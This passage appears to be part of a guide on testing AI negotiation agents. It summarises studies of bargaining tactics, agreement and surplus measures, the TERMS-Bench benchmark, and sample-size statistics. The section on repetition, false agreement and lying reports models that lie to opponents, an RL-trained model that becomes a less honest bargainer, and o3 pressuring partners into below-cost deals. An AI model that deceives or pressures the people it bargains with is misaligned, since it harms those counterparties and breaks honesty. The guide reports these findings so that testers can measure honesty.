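Negotiators can also reach equal scores by bargaining in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and a program written for the task. Players traded colored chips in groups of three, and each player valued the chips differently. They could propose, accept or refuse trades but not send messages.

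In the version with three colors, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and groups of GPT-4o players achieved 62%. People usually offered about as many chips as they requested, and other people often refused. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and other copies usually accepted. The program estimated the other players' values and proposed the trade that should earn it the most. The other players often refused, but its groups still achieved the largest gains, 74% to 80% across the versions of the game.

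Each group contained only one kind of player, so whatever one copy of GPT-4o gave away went to another copy. A greedy partner might have exploited the same generosity. The result is a good reason to test an agent with partners unlike itself. It is weak evidence about current models, because both language models date from 2024.

Qian and colleagues also checked whether each trade ruled out a better one later. In one game, a player traded nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red ones. That trade would have gained the first player $2.00, but they had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often missed gains by trading early like this. A tester could run a similar check with a simulated partner by replaying a conversation from the point where the agent accepted and making the agent hold out for one more turn.

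### A high opening or a refusal to concede

An agent can open with an extreme demand and then compromise, or open moderately and refuse to concede. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer opened with an extreme offer of $10 for the cologne and later paid $30. The 2018 agent that lost the fitness tracker refused to concede, asking for $36 three times.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* measured the two habits separately in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations. Five language models each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 600 products. A deal could suit both sides for 400 of them. The concession rate is the average share of the gap between a side's current offer and its limit that the side gives up each round.

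As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the other models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller. The table covers products for which a deal was possible, and the last column counts failures as zero.

| Model and role | Concession rate | Surplus share per deal | Agreement rate | Overall surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, seller | 0.55 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
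| Gemini 2.5 Pro, seller | 0.43 | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| o3, buyer | 0.47 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, buyer | 0.67 | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% |

Based on its averages, o3 would open at $304 for an item that cost the seller $100, then drop to about $192. That second price is still nearly as high as the other sellers' opening prices.

o3 had both the largest surplus share and the highest agreement rate in each role. Its lead in agreement as a seller was tiny, since GPT-4.1 closed 95.2%, but GPT-4.1 captured only 57.7% of the surplus per deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of all the buyers, yet it got the worst prices and closed the fewest deals. Its negotiations as a buyer were also the shortest, and the researchers connect its lost deals with a tendency to walk away. Conceding quickly on price therefore does not guarantee agreement.

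The tournament included only five models, so it cannot show that o3 succeeded because it opened high. o3 may have been better at bargaining in general. The concession rates also cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, which leaves out the deadlocks, where a refusal to concede matters most. A tester should calculate the rates over every conversation. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

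In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) provide better evidence about openings, because they changed what a model knew without changing the model. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew each other's limits, the buyer captured 52% of the surplus. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer captured 70%. Across the five models tested, the side that didn't know the other's limit opened beyond it about two thirds of the time, while the informed side opened less aggressively and conceded more. Agreement rates stayed between 97.5% and 100%, but the partners were again language models, which may tolerate extreme openings better than people do.

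### Repetition, false agreement and lying

Counting identical messages misses reworded demands, so the tester should also convert each message to a formal offer and count how often the agent repeats an offer after a refusal. The tester should separately count false agreements, in which the agent opens a message with "deal" and then changes the terms. Walkaways should also be separated from negotiations in which the two sides recorded different deals, since both score zero. Formatting mistakes can also look like hard bargaining if they are counted as lost deals. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, only 68% of Claude Opus 4.5's final records were valid, often because it added an explanation to an otherwise correct record.

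An agent can also raise its score by lying. Zhu and colleagues used language models to judge honesty and found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model for its own profit, and it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, the two sides' total gain fell below that of the untrained models. The tester should therefore check honesty and total gain as well as profit.

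Two judge models ranked Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments for honesty in almost the same order but gave different absolute scores. A tester should therefore use the same judge for every agent in a comparison.

### Cases where walking away is right

If every test case allows a good deal, an agent that accepts anything gets a perfect agreement rate. The tester should therefore include cases where no good deal is possible, such as a buyer with a budget of $40 facing a seller with a cost of $50. Zhu and colleagues used such a case to screen 326 candidate models and rejected those that could not reliably walk away.

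When no deal suits both sides, the tester should count the agent's losses separately from its partner's. This was true of 200 products in the 2025 models' tournament. As a buyer, o3 almost never went over its own budget, but its opponents sold below cost in 5% of these cases. GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. A test that checked only whether o3 kept to its budget would miss its opponents' losses, and a company may not want its agent to push customers into such deals.

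### What TERMS-Bench measures

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test of price bargaining. The agent's bargaining partner follows fixed probability rules that the researchers know and the agent does not. A language model writes the partner's messages but does not affect its decisions. Each of 13 models took part in 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of these no deal was possible.

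The test reports six main measures. Three are the agreement rate when a deal is possible, the surplus share per deal, and the product of the two. The others are how often the agent agrees when no deal should happen, how often it breaks a rule or its own price limit, and how accurately it guesses the partner's limit, urgency and attitude. These are some of the results when a deal was possible:

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus share per deal | Overall surplus share |
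|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed rule, concedes 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Fixed rule, concedes 1% per offer | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude but captured much less of the surplus. The rule that gave up 1% of its remaining room with each offer did worse than the one that gave up 30%, so conceding slowly was not enough to produce good prices.

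To find out why an agent got a poor result, Zhang and colleagues also told it the partner's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. This information helped GPT-4o-mini only a little, so its problem was mainly how it bargained. Grok 4.20 recovered nearly all of its lost surplus, so it had mainly lacked information. A developer could use the same test to decide whether a trained agent needs a better model of its partner or a better strategy.

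The partner's rule for walking away limits what the test can establish. The partner can leave only after a grace period, and only if the agent's current offer is beyond the partner's own limit. The chance that it then leaves is

σ(a + b × shortfall + c × time)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, the shortfall is the distance between the offer and the partner's limit, and a, b and c are fixed settings. The chance rises with the shortfall and with time.

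Suppose the partner is a seller that cannot go below $30. If the agent keeps offering $25, the seller may leave once the grace period is over. If the agent offers $31 every round, the seller may keep refusing but will not leave before the rounds run out. A person might well leave, so a 99% agreement rate in TERMS-Bench does not predict the rate with people.

The partner also never agrees to a price beyond its own limit, so in the cases with no possible deal, the test can detect an agent that accepts a loss but not one that, like o3, pressures its partner into a loss.

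### How many conversations are enough

The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one test to the next by chance. For the difference between two walkaway rates, p and q, with n conversations per agent, it is

√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

With 100 conversations per agent and walkaway rates of 20% and 10%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0016 + 0.0009), or 0.05. The difference of 10 percentage points is two standard errors, barely above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance at the usual 95% level. The data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

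Even if the true rates are 20% and 10%, a test of this size will find a significant difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 conversations per agent. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 15%, each agent needs about 900.

The human study in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* was close to the first case, with about 100 conversations per agent and walkaway rates near 20% and 10% for the two agents of most interest. Its published standard errors allow the same calculation for points. Compared with the standard selfish agent, the one trained with a selfish partner had these differences:

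| Measure | Difference in average points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person's overall score | +1.48 | 3.4 |
| Joint points per negotiation | +1.81 | 2.3 |
| Agent's overall score | +0.32 | 0.7 |

The study is therefore good evidence that changing the training partner helped people, but very weak evidence that it helped the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.32 points, the study would need about 1,700 conversations per agent.

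Other human studies have similar limits. In Zhu and colleagues' two studies with GPT-5, about seven of 89 sessions and about four of 55 ended without a deal. Four failures in 55 sessions are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 3% to 17%. The main analysis of the second study used 40 sessions, and the students' lead of 7.6 percentage points over GPT-5 was not statistically significant. Working back from the published p-value, the results roughly fit anything from a 6-point lead for GPT-5 to a 21-point lead for the students, so they don't show that the two sides are equal.

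Verma and colleagues had 16 people test their seller. If 16 people each negotiate once and nobody walks away, the true walkaway rate could still be as high as 17%. Kwon and colleagues made better use of their 101 participants by having each one negotiate with every agent, which removes much of the variation between people, but a bad experience with one agent can affect how someone treats the next.

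Tests between models can be much larger. Liu and colleagues ran four negotiations for each of 128 products. The four negotiations over a product are not fully independent. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, though, there was a gap of 16 percentage points between the trained buyer's agreement rate and that of GPT-5.4 as the buyer, which is more than three standard errors even if each product counts as a single observation.

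Testing many agents also produces false positives. Six equally good agents make 15 pairs, so at the 95% confidence level a tester should expect about 0.75 significant differences by chance. With a budget of 600 human conversations, it may be better to narrow the six agents to two using simulated partners that can walk away, then give each of the two 300 conversations with people. If their true walkaway rates were 20% and 10%, the tester would have about a 93% chance of detecting the difference.
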